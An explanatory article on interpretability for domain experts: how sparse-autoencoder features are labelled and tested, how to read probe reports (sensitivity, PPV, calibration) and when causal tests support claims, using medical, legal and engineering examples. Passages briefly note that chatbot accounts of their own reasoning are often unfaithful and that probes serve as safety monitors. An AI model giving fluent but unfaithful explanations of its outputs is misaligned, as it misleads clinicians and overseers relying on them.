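# How interpretability findings are communicated to clinicians, lawyers and engineers

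## What an interpretability finding is, and who has to read it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. It is needed because developers design only the training process, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The network learns its own method for doing the task, and developers almost never understand that method.

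An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model represents or computes internally, together with the evidence for it. Researchers write up these findings mostly for one another. But the people who have to act on a model's output are often domain experts, trained in the field where the model is used, such as medicine, law or engineering, and not necessarily in machine learning. Few of them could rerun the experiment behind a finding, so they depend on the text they receive.

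### The basic concepts

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on medical triage. This model has 28 layers, and each computes 3,584 numbers per token. When the model processes "my chest feels tight" in a patient's message, any information it has extracted about cardiac risk is in those numbers.

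A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, because a model seems to spread each concept over many numbers and use the same numbers for many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to a recognisable kind of input. In a model that reviews contracts, one feature might respond to indemnity clauses, whatever their wording. The term can be confusing because many clinicians and data scientists use it to mean an input variable, such as age or serum creatinine. Sharkey and colleagues note that machine learning researchers also use it for several different ideas. Some researchers prefer "latent".

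A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list $c$ in which most entries are close to zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $c$. In the classic version, which Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, set out for medical readers, training minimises

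$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The left-hand term measures how badly the rebuilding went, the right-hand term grows as more features become active, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $c$ is a candidate feature. A person or a language model looks at the texts on which it is most active and writes a short feature label, though two physicians may write different labels for the same entry. For a patient with acute heart failure, the active features might carry labels such as "interstitial edema" and "cardiomegaly on chest x-ray".

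An SAE describes the activations at one layer. Metzger and colleagues note that a team has to train a separate SAE for every layer it wants to see, and that even a series of SAEs across several layers does not faithfully reconstruct the model's whole reasoning. They class SAEs as tools for auditing a model after the fact; an active "congestive heart failure" feature does not establish that the diagnosis is correct. An SAE's description of its own layer is also incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features, and its performance at predicting text fell to that of a model with a tenth of GPT-4's training compute.

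A probe tests only for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether its document-review model registers attorney–client privilege. Lawyers label a set of documents as privileged or not, the model processes them, and the researcher trains a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations alone. If the classifier does well on documents it has not seen, privilege can be read from the activations. How often the classifier errs, and on which documents, is a separate question.

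Input attributions score how much each input contributed to an output, without examining the model's internals. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, for example, three earlier admissions and low haemoglobin would each get a score. SHAP, the best-known method, varies the inputs and records how the output changes. Most controlled experiments with clinicians and other expert readers have tested input attributions, and their results apply to features and probes only by analogy.

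In a causal test, researchers change a component inside the model and check whether the output changes as the finding predicts. For example, two copies of a patient's note might differ only in a line recording a penicillin allergy. A researcher runs the model on both notes and copies the activations at one layer from the run with the allergy into the run without it. If the model then stops recommending amoxicillin, those activations affect the recommendation. Researchers can also delete a component, or steer the model by shifting its activations in a chosen direction.

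### Three kinds of claim

A research team might report finding something related to pregnancy in a model that suggests medication from a patient's record. The team could be claiming any of the following.

1. *Representation:* the model represents pregnancy. Its activations carry the information.
2. *Use:* the model uses pregnancy. The information affects which drugs it suggests.
3. *Single output:* the model withheld isotretinoin from this patient because her record mentions a pregnancy.

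In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) connect claims like these to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, where a counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next.

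To claim that a model represents something, researchers need a probe, or a feature with a tested label, that performs well on fresh examples. They also need a control, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual one, in which researchers assign random labels to words and compare how well the probe learns those with how well it learns the real ones. Joshi and colleagues, who are stricter about vocabulary than most of the field, would allow "decodable from this layer" on probe evidence alone, but not "the model represents it". Lay readers are safest taking "represents" in a paper about probes to mean "readable".

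To support a claim that a model uses the information a probe found, the researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction the probe identified and measuring how the output changes. The change should be larger than a random edit of the same size produces, and unrelated behaviour should stay the same. Even then, the result shows only that this component can shift the output on the tested prompts, and other components may have the same effect.

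In practice, the information a probe reads most easily from a model is not always the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the activations corresponding to the objects, yet swapping those parts had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although the probe could barely read the count there. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers broke a probe for true and false statements down into SAE features and switched groups of those features off. Switching off features chosen by taking their activations into account flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features that lined up best with the probe.

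In the medical example, Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 400 short patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a random hazardous case scores higher than a random benign one. In its written answers, the model identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). The team then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), found 3,695 features statistically linked to hazards, and set the top 20 to levels typical of cases the model had caught. No answer switched between missing and catching a hazard. Steering strongly along a different direction corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses.

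These numbers should be discounted somewhat. A better method for reading the model's free-text answers raised the 45% to 73%. The paper's gap of 53 percentage points also comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different quantity. A physician wrote half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half came from real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that recognised only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83%. That does not account for the 98%, but it leaves less for medical content to explain. The SAE was also weak, since the team had only the 400 cases to train it on and about 1,455 features were active on each token. The null result may therefore reflect the weakness of this SAE more than a limit of SAEs in general. The distinction between correlation and causal effect still holds, since thousands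 of features correlated with danger but changing the top ones did nothing.

Claims about a single output are the hardest to support. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can differ and one rerun proves little. A researcher has to fix that randomness, rerun this patient's record with only the pregnancy information altered inside the model, and state what stayed the same elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues consider such counterfactual claims largely unverifiable outside controlled settings. A claim that passes this test applies only to the case tested. Evidence about a model's average behaviour is not enough to support a claim about one output. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which the components that researchers had identified for a task matched the model's average behaviour well but its behaviour on individual examples poorly.

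Anyone with access to the tool can do a simpler check by deleting the pregnancy from the record and running the model again several times. This tests whether the answer depends on that line of the record, but not how it does.

Readers often mistake a representation claim for a single-output claim, and the wording of papers encourages the mistake. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They call the study a pilot and attribute the mismatch to the field's young vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest requires a causal claim, but a broader one covers any look at a model's internals, so a paper can use the term without reporting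 a causal test. Metzger and colleagues, who are otherwise cautious, write at one point that SAEs can reveal patterns "used by the model when generating outputs", although an SAE on its own shows only that the patterns are present.

### Four readers and their decisions

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should say who can act on a finding and what decision it supports. Their list of audiences ranges from AI developers and domain experts to policymakers and auditors. It has no entry for lawyers or for hospital committees that approve purchases, though both also have decisions to make.

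A clinician treating a patient has to accept the model's advice, override it or order another test, usually within minutes. The clinician therefore needs a claim about that one output, stated in clinical terms. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and has little use for a map of active pixels.

The committee decides about thousands of patients it will never see. Its main evidence is how well a tool performs on a population like its own, and an interpretability finding can add to this by showing that the tool performs well for a bad reason. If a causal test showed that a triage tool relies on patients' demographic details, the committee would have grounds to refuse it or demand a fix. That finding is a use claim, and the committee would want to know whether it holds for its own patients as well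 as for the test set.

A lawyer contests or defends a past decision, usually about one person, so the question is again about a single output. Legal requirements for explanation vary, but in litigation an opposing expert has a strong incentive to point out that a model can represent something without having made the decision because of it. A lawyer who alleges a pattern across many decisions is in a better position, because a use claim may be enough.

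An engineer who has to change a system can act on a use claim directly, by altering the component said to drive the failure and seeing whether the failure changes. The engineer can also find out quickly whether the claim was wrong, which the other three readers mostly cannot do. The engineer also needs a record of side effects and some reason to think that the edit works better than a simpler remedy, such as a new prompt.

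### The documents that reach them

Findings travel in a handful of standard forms.

| Artefact | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature page: a feature's label, examples, statistics and test results | Interpretability researchers, often with a language model drafting the label | Other researchers, engineers, experts who check labels | A representation claim; a use claim if it includes a causal test |
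| Probe report: what a probe detects, how its makers trained and tested it, how often it errs | The team that built the probe | Engineers, auditors, a committee's technical adviser | A representation claim, for data like the test data |
| Written explanation: prose about a finding or an output | A researcher, a vendor or a language model | Clinicians, lawyers, patients | Any of the three claims, but only as far as the evidence behind it goes |
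| Model card: a short account of purpose, data, performance and limits | The model's developer | Purchasing committees, engineers, lawyers | A judgement on whether the model suits a purpose and a population |
| System card: a longer safety and capability report | The AI laboratory that releases the model | Auditors, policymakers, engineers | Claims about the model as the laboratory tested it, sometimes including its internals |

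Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the last kind. It includes a safety audit that analyzed the model's internal activations, which Orgad and colleagues count among the better-validated uses of interpretability.

Four of these five documents describe a model in general, while the clinician and the lawyer usually have a question about one person. Only the written explanation is likely to address that question, but it is also the easiest to produce without evidence about the model's internals, because a chatbot will give a fluent account of its own reasoning on request. Sharkey and colleagues report repeated findings that such accounts are not entirely faithful, meaning they do not fully match what the model computed. Orgad and colleagues treat faithfulness and understandability as separate qualities, so a clinician can follow every step of an explanation without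 learning whether it is true of the model.

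## How a feature gets its name and its page

An SAE numbers its features but does not name them. Feature 2177 in one medical SAE, for example, is active on some passages and inactive on most. To name it, someone has to work out what the passages that activate it have in common. The usual procedure is to collect the inputs that activate the feature most, write a label, test whether the label predicts activation on new inputs, and publish the result as a feature page.

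Feature 2177 belongs to a medical search engine described in *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026), a paper from the research lab of the health-technology company Doctolib. The engine turns every question and passage into a list of 1,024 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each list as 3,072 features, at most 64 of them active, and the engine ranks passages by how closely their features match those of the question. Bouchacourt and Brison call SAE features "neurons", a word other researchers often reserve for the individual numbers inside the original model.

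### Collecting examples and writing a label

For each feature, Bouchacourt and Brison collect the five passages and five questions that activate it most, plus two passages that don't activate it. They give these texts, with the activation values, to a small medical language model called MedGemma. They instruct it to list what the active texts share, use the inactive ones to narrow the explanation, and choose the simplest theme that fits. If the examples split between two themes or have nothing in common, the model should report that. It then produces a topic of one to three words, a description of one or two sentences, and up to ten keywords. They also instruct it to use plain language, such as "heart attack" instead of "MI".

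Physicians can write labels too. Metzger and colleagues point out that this is slow and expensive, and an SAE with thousands of features needs thousands of labels.

The five examples that activate a feature most strongly can give a narrow picture of it. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on two small language models processing about 195,000 medical questions and answers. To label a feature, they sort its activating texts into ten bands by strength and sample evenly from all ten. They also show the labelling model which words the feature makes more likely in the language model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) worked with 909,873 CT and MRI images. They take the 20 images that activate a feature most and keep the five that are least alike, so the label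 has to fit some variety.

Gene data need more preparation, because nobody can read the examples directly. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how strongly each gene is expressed in a cell, so one example is a list of 1,200 or 8,000 values. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, start with the ten cells that activate a feature most. For each of these they find the most similar cells on which the feature is silent. They then swap in one gene value at a time from a silent cell and record how far the activation falls:

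$$a_l = c(x) - c(\tilde{x}_l)$$

Here $c(x)$ is the feature's activation on cell $x$, and $\tilde{x}_l$ is the same cell with only the value of gene $l$ replaced. An immunologist labels the feature from a list of genes ranked by average $a_l$, highest first. This is a causal test of what activates the feature, but not of what the feature does to the model's output.

### Testing the label

A label is a guess based on a handful of examples. To test it, researchers ask a second reader, usually another run of a language model, to predict from the label alone which new inputs will activate the feature.

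Bouchacourt and Brison pick up to three passages on which the feature is among the 20 strongest and up to three on which it is inactive. They exclude the texts used to write the label and all other passages from the same articles. MedGemma reads the label and a passage and estimates the probability that the feature is active. The label's score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between these estimates and the feature's actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing.

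Labels averaged $r$ = 0.44 on the collection that supplied the examples, but the same labels averaged between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections, so a label that works on one kind of document may do noticeably worse on another. Bouchacourt and Brison also tried a much cruder label that takes no language model to produce, a list of the words most distinctive of the feature's top examples. It also scored 0.44, while raw examples without any label scored 0.31. A summary evidently helps the judge, but the fluent description helped hardly more than the word list.

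MedGemma had scored its own output, so Bouchacourt and Brison repeated the scoring with two other small models. The correlations stayed positive on every collection.

Wesp and colleagues check their labels with a multiple-choice test. A second copy of the labelling model is given five images and has to pick the right description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from one image model and 70 of 100 from another, where guessing would give 20. The test is easier than it sounds, because it uses the same images that the label came from, not unseen ones, and the wrong answers are descriptions of randomly chosen other features. The 100 features also scored highest on a measure of how consistently their top images show the same organs. No radiologist took part, and Wesp and colleagues name expert evaluation as a key next step.

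### What a feature page contains

Bouchacourt and Brison's entry for feature 2177 is a short feature page. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts longer ones for open language models.

| Field | Entry for feature 2177 | What it tells a non-specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2177 | Where to find the feature in this SAE. Another SAE's 2177 is unrelated. |
| Label | "bone" | A language model's guess at the theme, in one to three words |
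| Description | Texts about bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and bone cells | A narrower claim than the label, since it does not mention fractures |
| Keywords | Bone, regeneration, cells, tissue, remodelling, vascularization | The model's choice of words that best describe the theme |
| Distinctive terms | Bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised | A word count from the top examples. "Recognised" is probably an accident of using so few texts. |
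| Top passages | 0.29 for a passage on scaffolds in bone tissue engineering | The evidence for the label, which an expert can check directly |
| Top questions | 0.27 for a question about cells in bone grafts | The same evidence for what users type |
| Example from another collection | 0.27 for a passage on how physical activity maintains bone mass | A sign that the label carries over to other material |

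The passages are the most useful field for a clinician, who can judge them without knowing any machine learning. The numbers beside them are easy to misread as probabilities. An activation of 0.29 measures how strongly the feature responded, and 0.29 is high for this feature, since it comes from one of the feature's top passages.

The entry omits several things a careful reader would want. It has no test score for this label, no weakly activating examples, and no engine results with the feature switched off. It also does not give the feature's frequency, which helps to separate broad features from specific ones. In one of the SAEs that Wesp and colleagues trained, the median feature was active on roughly 40,000 images at the coarsest level and 1,200 at the most detailed level.

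A feature page also applies only to one particular SAE. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on the same model and data learned substantially different features when only the random starting point changed. If a lawyer asks a second laboratory to confirm what feature 2177 means, the laboratory should use the same SAE, because a newly trained one may have no equivalent feature.

### Tests with physicians and an immunologist

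Five medical experts took the prediction test for Bouchacourt and Brison. The experiment used 30 features and 30 passages, 15 of which activated the feature being tested. Each expert read the label's description and a passage, then rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active. Their average rating correlated with whether the feature was actually active at $r$ = 0.81, had an AUROC of 0.92, and gave the right answer for 27 of the 30 passages.

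The experiment's 30 features were drawn at random from the 60 whose labels had scored best in the automated test, roughly the top 2% of the dictionary's 3,072 features. A physician who wants to know why the engine returned a certain passage has to read whichever features were active, and most of those will fall outside the top 60, where the 90% figure does not apply.

Some labels will also have reached the top 60 by luck, because each automated score rests on at most six passages and theirs were easy. The gap between 0.81 and 0.44 doesn't measure how much better physicians are than MedGemma. The 0.44 covers a much wider range of features, and the 0.81 is for the average of five people, which tends to be more accurate than one person reading alone. The uncertainty is also wide with only 30 passages, since a standard 95% interval around 27 out of 30 runs from about 74% to 97%.

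The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that physicians can use the labels the automated test rates highest. It is unknown whether they can also use the labels it rates lowest, and finding out would require testing labels from the whole range of ratings.

In all three errors, the feature was active on a passage where the experts had concluded from the label that it would not be. They therefore missed three of the 15 active passages even with the best labels, which suggests that these features respond to somewhat more than their labels mention. The experts were right about all 15 inactive passages, but these were probably easier, because a passage on which a "bone" feature is inactive is usually about something else entirely.

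Claye and colleagues drew 20 SAE features at random for each of two gene-expression models, along with 20 of each model's own neurons, and gave all 80 to one immunologist in a blinded test. The immunologist saw the ranked genes for each item, with a short description of every gene, and answered questions about whether the item was interpretable. Based on the answers, SAE features were more interpretable than neurons in both models. Some features matched a cell type, such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte", and others a process, such as the secretion of chemokines.

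The team also labelled the same items automatically, by checking whether the top genes clustered in a known biological pathway. The SAE features again did better than the neurons. For nearly half of the SAE features, however, neither the immunologist nor the automated method found a label. Claye and colleagues suggest that some of these may reflect undescribed biology. Some may also be noise, and this experiment cannot separate the two. A random sample is the better guide to how much of an SAE an expert can interpret, though this one relies on a single person's judgement.

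The two methods sometimes gave the same feature different kinds of name. For one feature, the immunologist wrote "Plasmacytoid dendritic cells", a cell type, while the pathway method returned "Positive regulation of immune response", a very broad process. The pathway method can only return names that are already in its database, and 5,113 of the 8,000 genes that one of the models takes as input have no process listed there. Claye and colleagues warn that this biases labels towards well-studied biology.

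### Names from existing expert annotations

Researchers can also start with names that experts already use. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) does this for prostate cancer. Pathologists grade a prostate biopsy by the architecture of its glands. They assign tumour regions to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, each of which covers several named structures. For example, pattern 4 includes cribriform glands, which look like a sieve, and pattern 5 includes comedonecrosis, where the tissue in the middle of the tumour has died.

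The team trained an SAE with 2,048 features on biopsy images. It then used 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined nine kinds of structure. For each structure, a small added layer learned to predict from the features what fraction of the pathologists had marked a given spot. A penalty forced this layer to rely on few features, and the team named those features after the structure. This produced 69 named features across six structures. The other three structures were too rare in the annotations to model reliably, and 1,979 features remain unnamed.

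The SAE kept training during this step, so the procedure partly shaped the features to fit the names. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers can build features around the pathologists' vocabulary, but weaker evidence that the original image model already had matching features.

A separate network grades the biopsy from all 2,048 features, so Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features to zero and counted how many regions the network still assigned to each pattern. As a control, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features that matched the named set in size and in how often they were active. The table gives the results on 100 test slides.

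| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls of that pattern | Range for the 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

On all 506 test slides, calls fell by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9% when the named features were removed. This supports the use claim that the grading network relies on those features. About half of the pattern 4 calls remained, so much of the evidence for that pattern must be in unnamed features. Removing the pattern 3 features also raised pattern 4 calls by 52%. A pathologist should know that the network tends to move to a higher grade when its evidence for the lower one disappears.

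A stricter control would be useful. The named features account for a median of 42% of all activation in tumour tissue, although they make up only 3.4% of the dictionary. Random features that are active as often may be active mostly outside the tumour, where removing them would hardly affect a cancer grade.

The names are also more accurate for some structures than for others. All 16 features named for well-formed glands responded most to those glands, but only one of the five named for comedonecrosis responded most to comedonecrosis. The other four overlap heavily with the features for cords, another pattern 5 structure, because the two often appear together in the pathologists' drawings. Removing the five features eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls. A pathologist could easily conclude from this that the network relies on dead tissue, when it may be responding mostly to cords. Zafeiriou and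 colleagues have not yet tested the system in use by pathologists, but they propose such a study.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use existing annotations to score SAEs. They work with photographs of birds and everyday objects, so the results apply to medicine only by analogy. For each annotated attribute, such as a striped belly, they search for up to three features that together are active on the pictures with that attribute and inactive on the rest. In every type of SAE they tried, small groups of features matched the annotations better than single features did. This is a problem for the usual format, which gives each feature one page and one label, because there may be no single page that describes the striped belly.

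Klotz and colleagues then tested whether matched features respond to the attribute itself. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and recorded whether the matched features changed as they should. For one common type of SAE on the bird pictures, larger dictionaries gave better matches but, beyond a certain size, worse responses to the edits. Some features evidently match an annotation because they respond to something that often appears with the attribute, such as the background. Similarly, a feature in a chest X-ray model could match "collapsed lung" because it responds to the drain that doctors insert to treat one.

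### How a label can mislead

The search engine from Bouchacourt and Brison has a feature whose label is too narrow. The feature, labelled "pandemic impact", is active for the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", but neither the question nor the top-ranked passage is about a pandemic. The feature probably responds to how health problems affect people's lives in general, and its strongest examples happened to be about a pandemic. A clinician who saw only the label might report a fault in the engine, although the feature is helping to find the right passage.

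Using examples from across the whole range, as O'Neill and colleagues do, would make this mistake less likely. It also helps with features that have more than one meaning. Klotz and colleagues' list of known SAE failures includes features that merge concepts that often occur together. If all five of the strongest examples come from one of those concepts, the label will cover only that concept, and the other will show up later as unexplained activations. Bouchacourt and Brison's instructions allow two themes to be recorded, but this only helps when both are among the examples.

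A feature can also be inactive on text that its label plainly covers. One cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one. Suppose an SAE has one feature for fractures and another for hip fractures. On a note about a broken hip, the hip fracture feature may be active while the fracture feature stays at zero. The label "fracture" is correct for every text on which the feature is active, but a hospital that used the feature to count fractures would miss hip fractures like this one.

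The usual test is badly suited to catching absorption. Researchers take passages that activate the feature and passages that don't, and check whether the label can be used to tell them apart. Absorption would appear as a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. Very few of the thousands of inactive passages are about fractures, so a random draw of three will almost never include one about a hip. To find such cases, a tester has to choose texts by their content, such as every note that mentions a broken bone, and then check how many activate the feature. Annotated data make this possible, which is a good reason to prefer the approach of Klotz and colleagues when annotations exist. Their search for groups of features also deals with part of the problem, since a group can include both the fracture feature and the hip feature.

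A feature can also stay at zero for a simpler reason. Another question in the search experiment asked what laboratory monitoring newborns need when they take oral retinoids, a class of drugs for severe skin disease. The passage with the answer recommends checking serum lipids and liver function every three months. The feature labelled "laboratory" was at zero on it, apparently because the passage never uses the word. The engine ranked this passage twenty-third and ranked fourth a study of acne patients that mentions laboratory monitoring repeatedly but has nothing about newborns. The labels did help explain the ranking, since they showed that "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" had together outweighed "infant health", the only one of the four features that favoured the right passage. But a physician would call a liver function test a laboratory test, and the "laboratory" feature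 did not respond to one.

This engine computes its ranking directly from the features, so there is no doubt about their share in it. Most language models don't provide that guarantee. In the two passages about retinoids, the four features accounted for 53% and 35% of the match with the question.

A missing feature page is also weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. O'Neill and colleagues recall that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. An auditor who searches an SAE for "patient ethnicity" and finds nothing cannot conclude that the model ignores ethnicity.

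Finally, experts may disagree about a feature's name. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that is active on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of a heart tracing) and "troponin" (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Heart muscle dies and blood troponin rises in an infarction, but not in unstable angina. A feature that responds to any mention of troponin, whatever the test result, does not distinguish the two, so either label is more specific than the examples justify. "Acute coronary syndrome", which covers both, would be safer. With either of the narrower labels, a reader of the feature's page would see one diagnosis and have no hint that another physician would have chosen a different one.

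To limit the problem, Metzger and colleagues recommend that teams keep every rater's label instead of merging them into one, and report how far the raters agreed. They also recommend calibration rounds, in which raters compare their answers on practice cases before labelling begins, and sharing the work among several hospitals so that the vocabulary does not reflect only one institution's habits. The Gleason system already does something close to keeping every label. If one of three pathologists outlined a spot as cribriform, the training target for that spot was one third, which kept the disagreement in the data. This matters in prostate grading because experts often disagree about cribriform structures, as Zafeiriou and colleagues note.

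A single rater's doubts are also worth keeping. The immunologist who labeled a feature "Plasmacytoid dendritic cells" for Claye and colleagues wrote in the description that some of the genes did not fit and that the feature "likely relates" to those cells, but the label alone shows none of that uncertainty.

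## What a probe report says and what it leaves out

To build a probe, researchers choose a property, such as "contains a dosing error", and train a classifier to detect it in the model's activations, whereas with a feature they find something in the activations first and then look for a name. A probe works much like a diagnostic test, so a clinician can read its report much like a report on a new blood test.

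*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists probes among the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers first used probes to study models, and developers have since turned some of them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

### How researchers build a probe

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries and wants to flag drafts that contain a dosing error. A research team could build a probe for this in four steps.

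1. Pharmacists read a few thousand drafts and label each one "error" or "no error".
2. The model processes each draft, and the team saves the activations from one layer, either at a single token or averaged over many. Each draft becomes a list of numbers $x$.
3. The team fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, so that the score $s$ comes out high for drafts with an error and low for the rest.
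4. The team picks a threshold, and the probe flags every draft that scores above it.

The score is a weighted sum:

$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Here $d$ is the number of activations in the layer. Many teams convert $s$ into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The result looks like a probability but often doesn't behave like one. The weights also define a direction in the activations, which is why researchers write about a "truth direction" in a model.

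*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes to the linear classifiers that neuroscientists train on functional MRI data to decode what a brain is representing. A scanner gives only a blurred view of the brain, whereas a researcher with access to a model can read every activation exactly.

Researchers deliberately keep the classifier simple. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode linearly. A probe with several layers could compute the answer itself, so if a large enough probe succeeds, it is hard to know how much of the computation the model did.

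The team also has to keep related examples together when it splits its data into training and test sets. If one patient's drafts end up in both, the probe can score well by identifying the patient. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in a model's written reasoning, where activations from the same chain of reasoning are very similar. The researchers split their data by question, so the probe was never tested on a chain it had been trained on.

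### What the report should contain

A domain expert who has to decide whether to rely on a probe needs answers to six questions.

1. Who labelled the examples, by what procedure, and how often did two labellers agree?
2. Where did the test examples come from, and what share of them had the property?
3. At the threshold in use, what share of real cases does the probe miss, and how often does it raise a false alarm?
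4. Are the scores calibrated, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance?
5. How well does the probe work on data from somewhere else?
6. Did the researchers run a causal test, and what changed?

The labels matter most in fields where errors are hard to see. A legal citation can name a real case and still misstate what the court held. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) argues that legal hallucinations differ from ordinary factual errors because a passage can match legal style and still break a rule of doctrine or procedure. If the labellers only checked that each case exists, the probe would learn to detect invented cases, but a law firm might buy it to detect all bad citations.

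Results can also vary widely with the test material. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes probes trained to detect statements that the source text does not support. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the probe reached an F1 of 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a set of synthetic contradictions. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect. A report that gave only the news-summary result would be accurate but would mislead most buyers.

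### A worked example with invented numbers

A hypothetical probe checks 10,000 discharge summaries for dosing errors. It flags 90% of the summaries that contain an error (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't (a specificity of 95%). The table compares a hospital where 1% of summaries contain an error with one where 10% do.

| | 1% contain an error | 10% contain an error |
|---|---|---|
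| Summaries with an error | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors flagged | 90 | 900 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 495 | 450 |
| Total flags | 585 | 1,350 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 67% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value (PPV). With prevalence $\pi$, which is the share of summaries that contain an error, the formula is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \pi)}$$

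The probe is equally good in both hospitals. But at 1% prevalence there are 99 clean summaries for every faulty one, so a 5% false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real finds. For half the flags to be right at that prevalence, specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.1%, with sensitivity unchanged.

AUROC, the figure papers report most prominently, is identical in the two columns. It depends only on how often a faulty summary scores higher than a clean one, and adding thousands more clean summaries of the same kind doesn't change that proportion. AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including many that no ward would choose.

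Researchers still have a good reason to use AUROC. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, only 17% of the examples from one model had the property the probe was meant to detect, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time, but its AUROC would have been 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC is therefore a sensible way to compare two probes, but it isn't enough to decide whether to switch on an alarm.

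To make that decision, a ward needs to know the PPV at its own prevalence and at the threshold it will use, and how many errors the probe will miss. It can estimate its prevalence by having pharmacists check a random sample of summaries. A sample of three hundred would be enough to tell 1% from 10%, but not 1% from 2%.

A PPV of 15% may be acceptable. A pharmacist who reads only the flagged summaries will find an error in about one in 6.5, compared with one in 100 when reading at random. That is a good use of time if each check takes a minute and the errors are serious, but the same probe would be a nuisance if it interrupted a doctor at every flag.

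Prevalence affects calibration too. Researchers often train and test probes on sets in which half the examples have the property. Suppose a probe for errors in summaries is perfectly calibrated on such a set and gives one summary a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it contains an error. In a hospital where 1% of summaries contain errors, the odds before any test are 1 to 99. The same evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8% rather than the 90% a doctor might infer from the score.

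### Whether the model uses what the probe detects

A ward that only wants an alarm can use a probe without a causal test, as long as the probe's flags are right often enough. A causal test is needed to support a claim that the model relies on the information the probe detects, or that editing that information would correct the output.

In the simplest version of the test, called ablation, researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations while the model is running:

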